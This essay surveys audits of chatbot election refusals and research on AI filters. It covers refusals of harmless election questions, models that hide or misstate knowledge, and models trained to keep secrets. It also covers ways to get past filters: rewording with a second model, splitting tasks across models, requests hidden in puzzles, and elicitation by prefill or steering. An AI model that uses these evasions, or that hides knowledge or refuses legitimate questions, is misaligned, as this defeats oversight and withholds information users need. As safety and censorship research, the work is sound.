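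Language can affect the model as well as the filter. Refusal training can work better in languages for which developers have more examples. Translation can also change the question. DW's test of DeepSeek showed that a service may give the official position in one language and a long critical answer in another, so whether the filter blocks an answer may depend on what the model wrote.

Random sampling also affects these comparisons. The output filters of the Chinese services blocked most questions in some runs but not in others, so testing such a filter once in each language can suggest a difference that does not exist. Auditors can avoid this error by asking each version several times and checking whether the two versions differ more than repeated runs of the same version. Romano and colleagues ran each Copilot question twice, while Lipphardt and colleagues collected one answer per question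 from each route.

Services also change during a study. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, while the study was under way, and apparently did so more often for election questions. An auditor who had tested English in January and Spanish in February could have mistaken this change for a difference between languages.

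The evidence for a separate filter is much stronger when the blocked reply itself differs from a normal one. Romano and colleagues found in the code of Copilot's web page that its election refusals appeared in a different page element from ordinary answers and always had the same text. A refusal generated by the model would normally vary in wording and appear in the same element as other answers. This finding and Google's statement about its app and web page are better evidence for separate filters than the differences between languages. Lipphardt and colleagues had no comparable evidence and acknowledge that they cannot tell from outside whether policy, technical limits or something else caused the differences they found.

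An episode in late October 2026 shows how difficult the inference can be. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot within its search engine, would not say who had won the 2020 US presidential election and referred users to official records. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that the writer Charles C. Mann asked about 2020 and then 2024, in questions that differed by a single digit, and that AI Mode named the winner only for 2024. TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) compared AI Mode with the Gemini app, which named Joe Biden.

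Whether an answer was blocked depended on one detail of the wording and on the interface, as one would expect if AI Mode had a topic filter. Google instead attributed the block to a "technical gap" that affected 2020 and the 2022 Senate races. It said its systems check election answers against news reports or Associated Press data for recent elections and against historical records for older ones. By 29 October, AI Mode named Biden.

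Google's explanation could be true, but it doesn't obviously account for everything testers saw. UA.News' *Google AI Mode in the US avoided answering about the 2020 election* summarises tests by the technology site Ars Technica, in which AI Mode also avoided naming the winners of the 2012 and 2024 elections. Results differed between staff members, and repeating a question sometimes produced the winner's name. AI Mode answered directly over connections from Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. When testers asked why it avoided answering, it cited strict safety filters, but a model's account of its own workings is not reliable evidence. Molloy's (2026) *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* objects that nobody outside Google can check the company's explanation. IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'* notes that no evidence of political interference has emerged.

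### Should chatbots answer election questions?

The case for restricting election answers is that chatbots often get them wrong. When AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch tested Copilot on elections in Switzerland and two German states in October 2023, about a third of its answers contained factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok had at least one factual error. In October 2026 data reported by NPR, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan election that were later than the real ones. These studies used different questions and definitions of an error, so their figures don't show a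 trend.

A wrong deadline can make someone miss their chance to vote, which is worse than a refusal that links to the election office and delays them by a minute. Stanusch and colleagues therefore consider strict, consistent blocking better than ChatGPT's approach in 2024, unless a company has other effective safeguards.

But blocking by topic also withholds answers that a chatbot could easily get right. In July 2024, Copilot blocked all 20 matching questions in English, including one about how often US presidential elections take place. AlgorithmWatch's manual analysis found clear factual errors in only about 5 to 10 percent of the answers that Copilot did give about the German state elections. The blocked questions may have been harder, but a general block is more difficult to defend at that error rate than at Gemini's 45 to 60 percent through the API.

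Providers now mostly argue for better answers. Anthropic claims in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that models can benefit the democratic process if they answer accurately and impartially. Claude has made errors about voting, so it does not always meet this condition. Even if chatbots answered every question, they would not treat all voters equally. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) cites tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that found an average difference of 16 percent between chatbots' performance in English and Spanish on some general questions.

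The objection to uneven and undisclosed blocking applies even if restrictions are justified. A German speaker who got an answer from Copilot in July 2024 could not have known that Microsoft's filter would probably have blocked the same question in English. Microsoft either exposed German speakers to answers it considered too risky for English speakers or withheld good enough answers from English speakers for no good reason.

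Companies may reply that publishing the rules would help people evade them. Romano and colleagues answer that anyone determined enough to study the rules could more easily run their own model. That is convincing for an organised propaganda campaign, but less so for a casual user who would simply try other words. A company can, however, disclose which elections, languages and products a restriction covers without publishing the terms that trigger it. In 2024, for example, Google said that its restriction applied to the Gemini app and web page, which gave developers reason to expect that they would need their own safeguards.

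## What theory says a filter can and cannot detect

Even if a company keeps its list of blocked terms secret, the list catches only the wordings its makers thought of. For example, a writer can replace five parts of the harmless question "Could you tell me when the town library opens on Saturday morning?": the polite opening, the "when", the library, the verb and the day. Six versions of each part give 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 wordings. Ten replaceable parts with six versions each would give about 60 million.

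A filter that blocks the word "library" would stop questions about library cards and miss "the place that lends books". To catch all 7,776 wordings and little else, a filter has to classify sentences by their meaning. Blocklists for computer programs have the same problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that no finite blocklist can catch every program that behaves in a given dangerous way, because infinitely many programs differ in their text but do the same thing.

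Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can be guaranteed to judge meaning correctly, and they developed the argument in a conference paper, *Position* (2024). They model a filter as a rule that passes every text in a permitted set and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Checking is easy if the permitted set depends on which characters a text contains, as with a list of banned slurs. Their arguments mainly concern rules about what a text means or does, such as a ban on explaining how to commit tax fraud.

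### The link to undecidable problems

Language models can write programs, and a provider may want to block harmful ones. This runs into a limit discovered in 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no test can always determine whether a program will eventually stop. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that applies the test to itself and does the opposite, running forever if the test predicts that it will stop and stopping if the test predicts that it won't. The test would be wrong either way. Problems that no procedure can solve correctly in every case are called undecidable.

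A perfect filter for programs would solve Turing's halting problem. For example, a rule might forbid programs that print "hello". If a program prints nothing, adding a final instruction to print "hello" creates a new program that breaks the rule exactly when the original stops. A filter that always judged the new program correctly would therefore also determine whether the original stops. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

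Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if the rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. If a filter misjudged only finitely many, someone could list and correct those mistakes to make a perfect filter. So when the rule is undecidable, a filter that never misses a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones. This is also true when the filter is a language model.

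The theorem assumes texts of unlimited length and computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. If answers have a maximum length, a table could in principle list the correct verdict on each one. No one could build that table, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token answers has 470 digits. But this is a practical obstacle, and a filter that uses shortcuts may still work well enough.

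The theorem also has little bearing on most topic restrictions. The proof covers only programs, although *Position* sums up its result as though judging any text by its meaning were undecidable. Checking whether an answer names an election candidate does not require predicting a program's behaviour. Amer and colleagues do extend the limit to truth, since no filter can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one.

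### Reversible transformations

Another argument in *Position* applies to texts of limited length. If a text is forbidden, so is any transformed version that the user can turn back into the original. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can carry out any such transformation on request, and that the filter has no information about which ones the user can reverse.

If a model has only ten possible answers and three are forbidden, a reversible transformation can swap the three forbidden answers with any three of the seven permitted ones. Any permitted answer can therefore stand for a forbidden one under some transformation. A filter that sees only the answer cannot rule this out, so it would have to block all ten answers to be certain. The same reasoning applies to the set of all texts up to a fixed length, so the filter must allow all of them or none.

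The conclusion follows from strong assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that models may not carry out every transformation correctly and that users typically don't know in advance which answers the filter permits. An arbitrary pairing of answers also requires a table that links harmless sentences to forbidden texts, and a user who has that table already has the forbidden texts. A general-purpose code needs no such table, but its output usually looks unlike ordinary language, and a filter can block it for that reason alone.

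The result also applies only to filters that look at the answer alone. Users normally have to tell the model which transformation they want, so a filter that reads both the question and the answer has more information. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their result does not cover such a filter, though they expect it to face other problems. A filter also does not need to be certain. Almost any weather report could in theory be a coded message, but a provider can reasonably assume that it isn't.

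### Permitted answers that add up

Even a filter that judged every text correctly could fail to keep forbidden content from a user. The user could obtain the content in parts, each permitted on its own, through separate conversations and then combine them. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts. The filter checks one exchange at a time and has no information about what the user will combine it with.

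Data protection has had the same problem. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) recounts that early attempts to anonymise datasets removed names and other direct identifiers. The remaining details could still identify a person, because they could form a unique combination, especially alongside information from elsewhere.

*Position* applies the argument to the extreme case of a service that can return only two different answers. Each answer can still convey up to one bit of information, and enough bits can convey any text. If nothing restricts the questions, an output filter can therefore guarantee secrecy only by always returning the same answer.

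But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. For example, any chatbot will supply all the letters of the alphabet, but they don't help someone reproduce a text they don't already know. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case. It is probably greatest from users who already have some expertise and lack only a few pieces.

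*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes a way to measure how much the answers reveal together. It compares the user's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before the exchange (*p*) and afterwards (*q*), and defines the leakage as *q* × log(*q*/*p*). With natural logarithms, a rise from 10 to 90 percent gives a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the user still has less than 1 percent confidence in the correct answer.

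A provider could then limit the expected leakage of each answer to a small amount, *ε*. If the answers meet certain independence conditions, *k* of them leak at most *k* × *ε* in total. The provider can stay within the limit by withholding answers at random. If the most revealing answer would leak *L*, it gives its real answer with probability *ε*/*L* and otherwise returns nothing.

This guarantee can require the service to leave most questions unanswered. Suppose *L* is 1 and the provider wants to keep the total leakage over 100 questions to 1. Then *ε* is 0.01, and the service can answer only one question in 100. Harmless users lose the same share of answers wherever the provider applies the method. The calculation treats every question as if it might be the most revealing one, because the service cannot recognise a user who starts a new conversation.

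### Filters with less computing power than the model

The arguments so far apply however much computing power the filter has. Ball, Gluch and colleagues studied what a fast filter can do in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), and revised their results for a conference paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). They assume that an input filter has much less computing power than the model it protects, which is realistic because a filter as large as the model would add a lot of delay and cost. They note that the largest version of Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, has around 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading chatbot models.

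In this set-up, the filter's developers can try as many prompts on the model as they like, but the filter cannot access the model's parameters when it runs. The filter must also let most harmless prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set number of steps to solve. The steps must be done one after another, so extra computers don't help. In the version Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver starts with a number and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two prime numbers that the maker chooses and keeps secret.

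For example, if *n* is 77, the starting number is 2 and *t* is 10, ten squarings give 16. Those squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder, 4, as the exponent. This gives 2⁴, which is also 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the maker still needs only a moment, while everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to carry out every step.

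Ball and colleagues prove that if puzzles exist that a model has time to solve but a much faster input filter doesn't, then there are models that no such filter can protect. Some harmful prompts for these models hide the real request in a puzzle, and the filter can't distinguish them from harmless prompts. The user and the model don't need to share a secret.

The proof uses an artificial model that looks for a puzzle in each prompt, solves it and follows the instruction inside, so it does not show that every model has this weakness. The theorem also does not rule out an effective filter with as much computing power as the model. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved, although cryptographers have several plausible candidates.

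Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, would need a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. A company that filters its own model, however, only needs a filter that works for that model. Ball and colleagues also say that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to promise perfect security, but one example can't show how often such weaknesses matter.

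For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove a similar result even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result concerns outputs whose harm becomes apparent only later, to someone who uses more computing power than the filter had. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Breaches of many political restrictions are easy to recognise. DeepSeek's filter, for example, needed little computation to find Xi Jinping's name. An answer that any reader understands at once is also hard to hide from a filter that can interpret text as well as the reader can.

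The 2026 paper concludes that effective filtering requires access to the model's parameters and about as much computing power as the model itself uses. Its theorem on input filters shows that filters much weaker than the model can fail, but not that equally strong ones would succeed. The need for access follows more clearly from the 2025 version, which also considers models that hold a secret key and collaborate with malicious users. Under standard assumptions, no filter without the key can detect the harmful prompts in a practical amount of time. This result matters more for models that someone has tampered with or that deceive their developers than for ordinary chatbots.

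*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also argues for examining the model's internal states, because they contain information that external filters miss. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that this could provide a guarantee. They regard internal states as an imperfect guide to what a text says, so a filter that reads them can still make mistakes.

### What a second model changes

At one wording a minute, a person would need about 130 hours to write out all 7,776 versions of the library question. A second language model can do the rewording quickly and for little money. Glukhov and colleagues showed that models can automatically reword forbidden requests as apparently harmless questions, as did Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

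How much rewording a question repeatedly helps depends on the filter, because the chances of missing each version are not independent. A filter that detects the question's meaning may block nearly every version, while a word list may miss every version that avoids one term. If the chances were independent and 5 percent each, 45 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one miss. A provider that watches for repeated blocks may also notice the user long before the 45th attempt.

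The second model also divides the evidence between providers. The provider whose model rewords the question sees the original but not the final answer, while the provider whose model answers it sees only the reworded question and the answer. If the user runs the rewording model on a personal computer, no provider sees the original. The answering provider can still compare the reworded question with the answer, but it learns less about what the user wanted.

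Jones and colleagues describe a further problem, in which models that are each safe alone become unsafe in combination. A strong model may be able to do a harmful task but refuse, while a weak one would comply but lacks the ability. A user can give the difficult, harmless parts to the strong model, whose safeguards still work as intended, and the easy, harmful part to the weak one.

Companies that test each model separately will miss this, and a rival's new release can create risks for a model that passed its tests a year earlier. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use. This takes a lot of work, since even 20 models form 190 pairs.

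A second model probably helps less with a single factual question than with a task that has many parts. The question may not be divisible, and if it is reworded too much, the answer may not address the original question.

Ball and colleagues prove that rewording prompts cannot always work as a defence either. The proof uses watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify text as the output of a particular model. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, so can a hidden request, and a filter limited to that kind of editing cannot reliably remove it. This proof also uses a model built for the purpose.

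### Guarantees and ordinary use

All these results concern guarantees. A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be right nearly all the time. For example, a rule for whole numbers that fails only at 1, 10, 100 and so on fails infinitely often, but only seven times in the first million. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. The average error depends on what people ask and how hard they try to get past the filter.

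Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus. Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as evidence of how hard the problem is in practice, but it is also evidence that imperfect detection can be useful, since people still use virus scanners to stop many viruses. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the cases that undecidability implies, but they think that transformations and combined answers could reliably defeat filters.

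Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that more filtering reduced harmful output but never to zero. This is weak evidence because they identified harm by keywords.

Whether a filter needs a guarantee depends on what it is for. If a chatbot restricts election questions to avoid misinforming voters, a filter that stops nearly all ordinary requests achieves most of its purpose, because few voters will try a dozen wordings to get a registration deadline. But one successful request for biological weapon instructions could be disastrous, and Glukhov and colleagues consider guarantees essential for threats to national security. Political censorship falls in between, since one user can publish an answer that the filter kept from most others.

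Amer and colleagues recommend that rules specify a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated kind of attacker. China's standard at least sets a rate, a 90 percent pass mark for a model's raw output. But a rate measured on sampled answers gives little information about users who keep rewording a question until one version passes.

They also warn that a stricter filter is not necessarily safer, because it may withhold a warning, a remedy or the information someone needs to see that the rule itself is wrong. For example, a filter that blocks every mention of a poison also blocks the first-aid instructions for it.

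### Access controls and their costs

Glukhov and colleagues propose treating filtering as a computer security problem. An access control system decides who may send what to whom, without judging whether the text is harmful. In *Position*, every user, model, tool and file has a trust level. A tool follows instructions only from users or models at its own level or above, and a model may not read files below its own level.

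These rules protect tools and data, but they are very restrictive. An email assistant with its owner's level of trust could not read a stranger's message, because the message might contain harmful instructions. Glukhov and colleagues admit that such a system would have limited practical use without exceptions, and they suggest using filters to decide which messages can pass. But the undecidability problem applies again to a filter that has to judge instructions.

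They propose allowing only a small set of approved templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]". People can check every template in advance, so the filter no longer has to judge free text. This could work for an email assistant with a few fixed tasks, but a general chatbot would lose most of its value. The provider would also still have to check what users could learn by combining approved answers.

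Amer and colleagues recommend controlling actions where possible. No filter can always predict from a program's text whether it will delete a file. A monitor that tracks the program as it runs only has to recognise the deletion when it is about to happen, and it can enforce a ban on deleting files perfectly if it detects every action and can stop each one. This approach suits AI agents that operate other software. It helps much less with a chatbot's answers, because the text is what the provider wants to control.

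For chatbots, access control mostly means giving different people different answers, as OpenAI does with its programme for life scientists. But people without the right credentials are denied some answers even if their purpose is harmless, and an approved user can pass answers on to others.

Glukhov and colleagues also suggested monitoring users. Monitoring can reveal repeated attempts from one account, but not requests that someone has spread across several accounts or companies. It also creates a record of who asked what. In a country that restricts political facts, that record could endanger people who only asked what happened in 1989.

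## Experiments on what restricted models know

Getting past a filter is only useful if the model behind it can state the facts. Tests of a live service rarely show whether it can, because filters, web search and hidden instructions can change the answer. Researchers can remove most of these influences by running the model themselves. Several developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen, publish the parameters, or weights, of some of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these "open-weight" models.

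A downloaded copy of a model runs without the provider's service, so it has no outside filter or web search unless the user adds them. Without these, any refusal or falsehood comes from the model itself. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a restriction in the weights is present in every copy, while one in the service affects only that service. They gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the place concerned. The Chinese models refused far more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. Open-weight models also showed this gap, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two kinds of restriction.

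The copy must also be the same model the service uses. The small versions of DeepSeek's R1, like the one Meyer ran on a laptop, do not meet this condition, and findings on them differ. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's political restrictions carried over to such versions. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) left out a Llama-based version because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1. This was possibly because Llama was uncensored.

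The possible causes of a missing or false answer predict different results.

| Explanation | Asking the same question repeatedly | Running the model locally | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside filter | An input filter blocks the same wording every time; an output filter may block only some answers | The block disappears | Unblocked answers are about as accurate as the model's answers on other subjects |
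| Trained suppression | Many refusals or falsehoods, with some correct answers among them | The problem remains | Low at first, but rises with methods that supply no facts |
| Missing knowledge | Errors vary, and correct answers are no more common than guessing would produce | The problem remains | Low with every method until someone supplies the facts |

The same answer can have several causes. Running a model locally rules out the filter, but researchers need further tests to tell whether the model was trained to withhold the information or never learned it.

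### Ninety questions for Qwen

Casademunt and colleagues ran such tests on two Qwen3 models, Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL-8B (8 billion). They started with 12 topics that Chinese models tend to censor, including the Tiananmen protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, Hong Kong, Covid and Xi Jinping. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each topic, Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used ten to tune their methods and tested the models on the other 90.

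The scoring gave 100 points to a correct answer, 50 to a refusal and 0 to a false answer. This favored questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer falsely over questions that it always refused. The selection makes the test harder for methods that only remove refusals, but it also means the results don't show how often Qwen gives false answers in ordinary use.

The researchers then made a list of facts for each question. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a model that answers freely on these topics, write 20 answers per question, and split these into single facts. They removed duplicates and any fact that appeared fewer than three times, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about the symbols people use to remember the events of 4 June 1989, the list includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank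 Man.

For each method, the Qwen models answered every question ten times. Gemini judged which reference facts each answer stated or contradicted, and scored the answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. Casademunt and colleagues report results for each answer separately, which corresponds to a user who asks once, and for all ten answers pooled. In the pooled results, a fact counts as stated if more answers state it than contradict it, and as contradicted if more contradict it than state it.

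Without any elicitation, a single answer from Qwen3-32B stated 45 percent of the facts on average. The model refused 6 percent of the time, and 37 percent of its answers contradicted at least one fact. Ten answers pooled together stated 69 percent of the facts. Repeating the question thus brought out many facts that a single answer left out, which is the result expected for trained suppression in the table. The smaller model stated 14 percent of the facts in a single answer and 26.5 percent in ten. Letting the models reason before they answered made little difference.

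### What elicitation brought out

Some elicitation methods change only the model's input, and others change the model itself. None of them supplies facts about the censored topics. The table gives the pooled share of reference facts that each model stated or contradicted.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
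| No elicitation | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Examples of truthful answers on other subjects | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Continuing a text, most effective version | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Continuing a text, least effective version | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Further training on honest answers | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
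| Steering activations towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |

An instruction to be truthful helped the larger model a little and the smaller one hardly at all. The smaller model's refusals rose from 18 to 35 percent of answers.

Honest examples worked much better, but probably not mainly because they were honest. Ordinary chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also raised the scores considerably. The censorship training may have focused on the first question in a conversation, which would make it less effective when other exchanges come first.

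In the continuation methods, the model continues a text that the researcher has begun. These methods gave some of the best results and also the worst. The most effective version produced long answers, which helps in a test that counts facts, but it also reduced contradictions, which length alone would not do.

Further training on honest answers about other subjects had by far the largest effect on the smaller model, raising the share of facts in its answers from 26.5 to 73.2 percent. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must have learned those facts earlier. Casademunt and colleagues also rule out that the facts came from a Western model that had written the training examples, because the training generally worked better when the censored models wrote the examples themselves. Even training on a standard set of chat exchanges made the answers more truthful,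 perhaps because it undid some of the censorship training.

Researchers can steer a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, in a chosen direction, or remove the pattern associated with refusals. Removing this pattern cut the smaller model's refusals from 18 percent to less than 1 percent, but the share of answers that contradicted a reference fact rose from 45 to 58 percent. A model that stops refusing may simply give more false answers, so a drop in refusals is a poor measure of whether an elicitation method works.

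The two best methods that need no access to a model's internals also worked on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which are much larger open-weight models.

| Model | No elicitation | Continuing a text | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

These figures are again the shares of facts stated in ten pooled answers. R1 stated far fewer facts than Qwen3-32B without elicitation and slightly more with it, so its low initial score evidently did not come from a lack of knowledge. The researchers apparently ran these large models through an outside host, which could in principle have filtered some answers. But a filter that blocks text would not explain why a third or more of the answers contradicted the facts.

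No method removed all falsehoods. Under the best method, 17 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers still contradicted at least one reference fact. R1's rate fell from 38 to 6 percent. That is close to the limit of the measurement, because 4 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's own answers contradicted the reference list made from its answers. Qwen3-VL-8B had its lowest rate, 15 percent, under the least effective continuation method, but only because its answers were so short that they stated just 9 percent of the facts.

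The true rate of falsehoods could be higher, because the fact counts don't include invented details that contradict nothing on the list. Gemini's overall score may reflect them.

### Models that judge their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the Qwen models could recognise their own falsehoods. They showed each model its earlier answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81 percent of the false answers and 8 percent of the true ones. GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers used as an upper bound, did slightly better, at 90 and 6 percent. The smaller Qwen model flagged 96 percent of its false answers but also 29 percent of its true ones.

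Results were worse when the researchers asked the models directly whether they had just made an inaccurate statement. The smaller model flagged 21 percent of its false answers and 52 percent of its true ones, so an admission from this model would have been misleading. All these rates exclude answers on which the accuracy measures disagreed, which were presumably the hardest to classify.

In a third approach, Casademunt and colleagues read the models' activations instead of asking them questions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations for unrelated statements, then used it to classify the censored answers as true or false. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true answers and its accuracy on false ones, was 71 percent for the larger model and 83 percent for the smaller, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers take this as further evidence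 that the models represent internally whether a censored statement is true.

The self-judgements fit that interpretation, but they don't prove that the models have the particular facts. A model could recognise the style of an official statement and mark it as false because such statements often are. Researchers could test this by giving the model true statements in official language and false ones in the language of a human rights report.

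### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare its reasoning with its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives articles censored in China. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 through DeepSeek's API to comment on each topic, almost always in Chinese.

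Only 12 of the 646 requests produced no answer; four returned an explicit error message and eight returned an empty reply. In another 72 cases, or 11.1 percent of all topics, the answer contained none of the topic words that had appeared in the reasoning. Qiu and colleagues count these as suppression without a refusal. Such cases were most common for topics about legal institutions, politics and history, and absent for technology and the environment.

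None of the 20 neutral comparison topics showed either problem. This is limited evidence of a difference, because even if neutral topics lost their topic words at the same 11.1 percent rate, a set of 20 would show no case about one time in ten. The share of topic words that each answer kept is better evidence, since it was significantly lower for the sensitive topics.

This comparison reveals little about what R1 knew. The topic words came from the question, so their appearance in the reasoning shows only that R1 had processed the question, and it may have had no facts to suppress. An answer can also discuss a topic without repeating the question's words.

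Qiu and colleagues estimated what R1 would otherwise have written by giving its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and using the reply as the expected answer. R1's real answers more often lacked words such as "government", "data" and "transparency", so they concluded that DeepSeek suppresses references to accountability. But the real answers also lacked "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which suggests that V3 was partly reviewing the reasoning instead of answering from it. V3 may also have its own restrictions. And because the requests went through DeepSeek's service, Qiu and colleagues cannot rule out a filter between the reasoning and the answer.

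### Models with a planted secret

Researchers have to infer from Qwen's and DeepSeek's answers that the models have the facts. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by training secrets into the models they studied. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. The third gave advice that suited a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. The secret word and the gender never appeared in the training data, so the first and third groups had to infer them from the examples.

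The researchers checked that each model used its secret. For example, they asked the gender models to choose between two answers where the right choice depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as an untrained model given the secret in its input, while untrained models without the secret scored at or near chance.

A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using different elicitation methods. Continuation methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. But nearly all methods failed on direct questions about the secret word, even though the earlier test had shown that the models used it. So a model may still have the knowledge when elicitation fails.

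Methods that read activations helped less. Activations from the secret-keeping models improved the guesses, while those from the original models mostly did not, so the signal came from the added training and was not invented by the guesser.

Planted secrets are an imperfect substitute for political censorship. Each secret came from a single round of training, and Cywiński and colleagues note that secrets that emerge over several stages of training may be spread more widely through a model and harder to extract. Methods that extract planted secrets also do not always work on censored models. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation was among the best methods for planted secrets, but in the Qwen tests it reduced the share of facts that Qwen3-32B stated from 69 to 54 percent.

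### Models that never had the facts

The opposite case is a model that lacks the facts because its developers removed them from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on text with and without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects.

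Results on the removed subject depended on the test format. The filtered models scored at chance when they rated each possible answer separately. They did better on multiple-choice questions, which models can partly solve from the form of the options. In the original version of the multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate a model's knowledge of a subject that was removed from its training data.

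O'Brien and colleagues also compared these models with ones that had learned the material before further training disrupted their use of it. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the disruption but had no such effect on the filtered models. This is the clearest experimental difference between suppressed and missing knowledge. Qwen behaved like the models with suppressed knowledge: training it on unrelated honest answers brought back facts that those answers did not contain.

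The filtered models resisted relearning the removed subject during 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. But they could answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore discuss a subject that its model never learned.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They deleted individual words and passages, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had deleted whole documents. The largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Some of their answers to health questions were gibberish, but others were fluent and false, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease among the causes of dry lips. A reader could easily mistake such an answer for deliberate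 misinformation.

Refusals can be just as misleading, because they don't show that a model has the knowledge it withholds. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model whose earlier training left out medical words refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, apparently because it only had to detect that the words were unfamiliar. The model whose earlier training left out whole documents learned the task badly and refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

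Removal of a topic from training data is seldom complete. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Information about a censored event could survive in the same way, in a passing reference in an article about something else.

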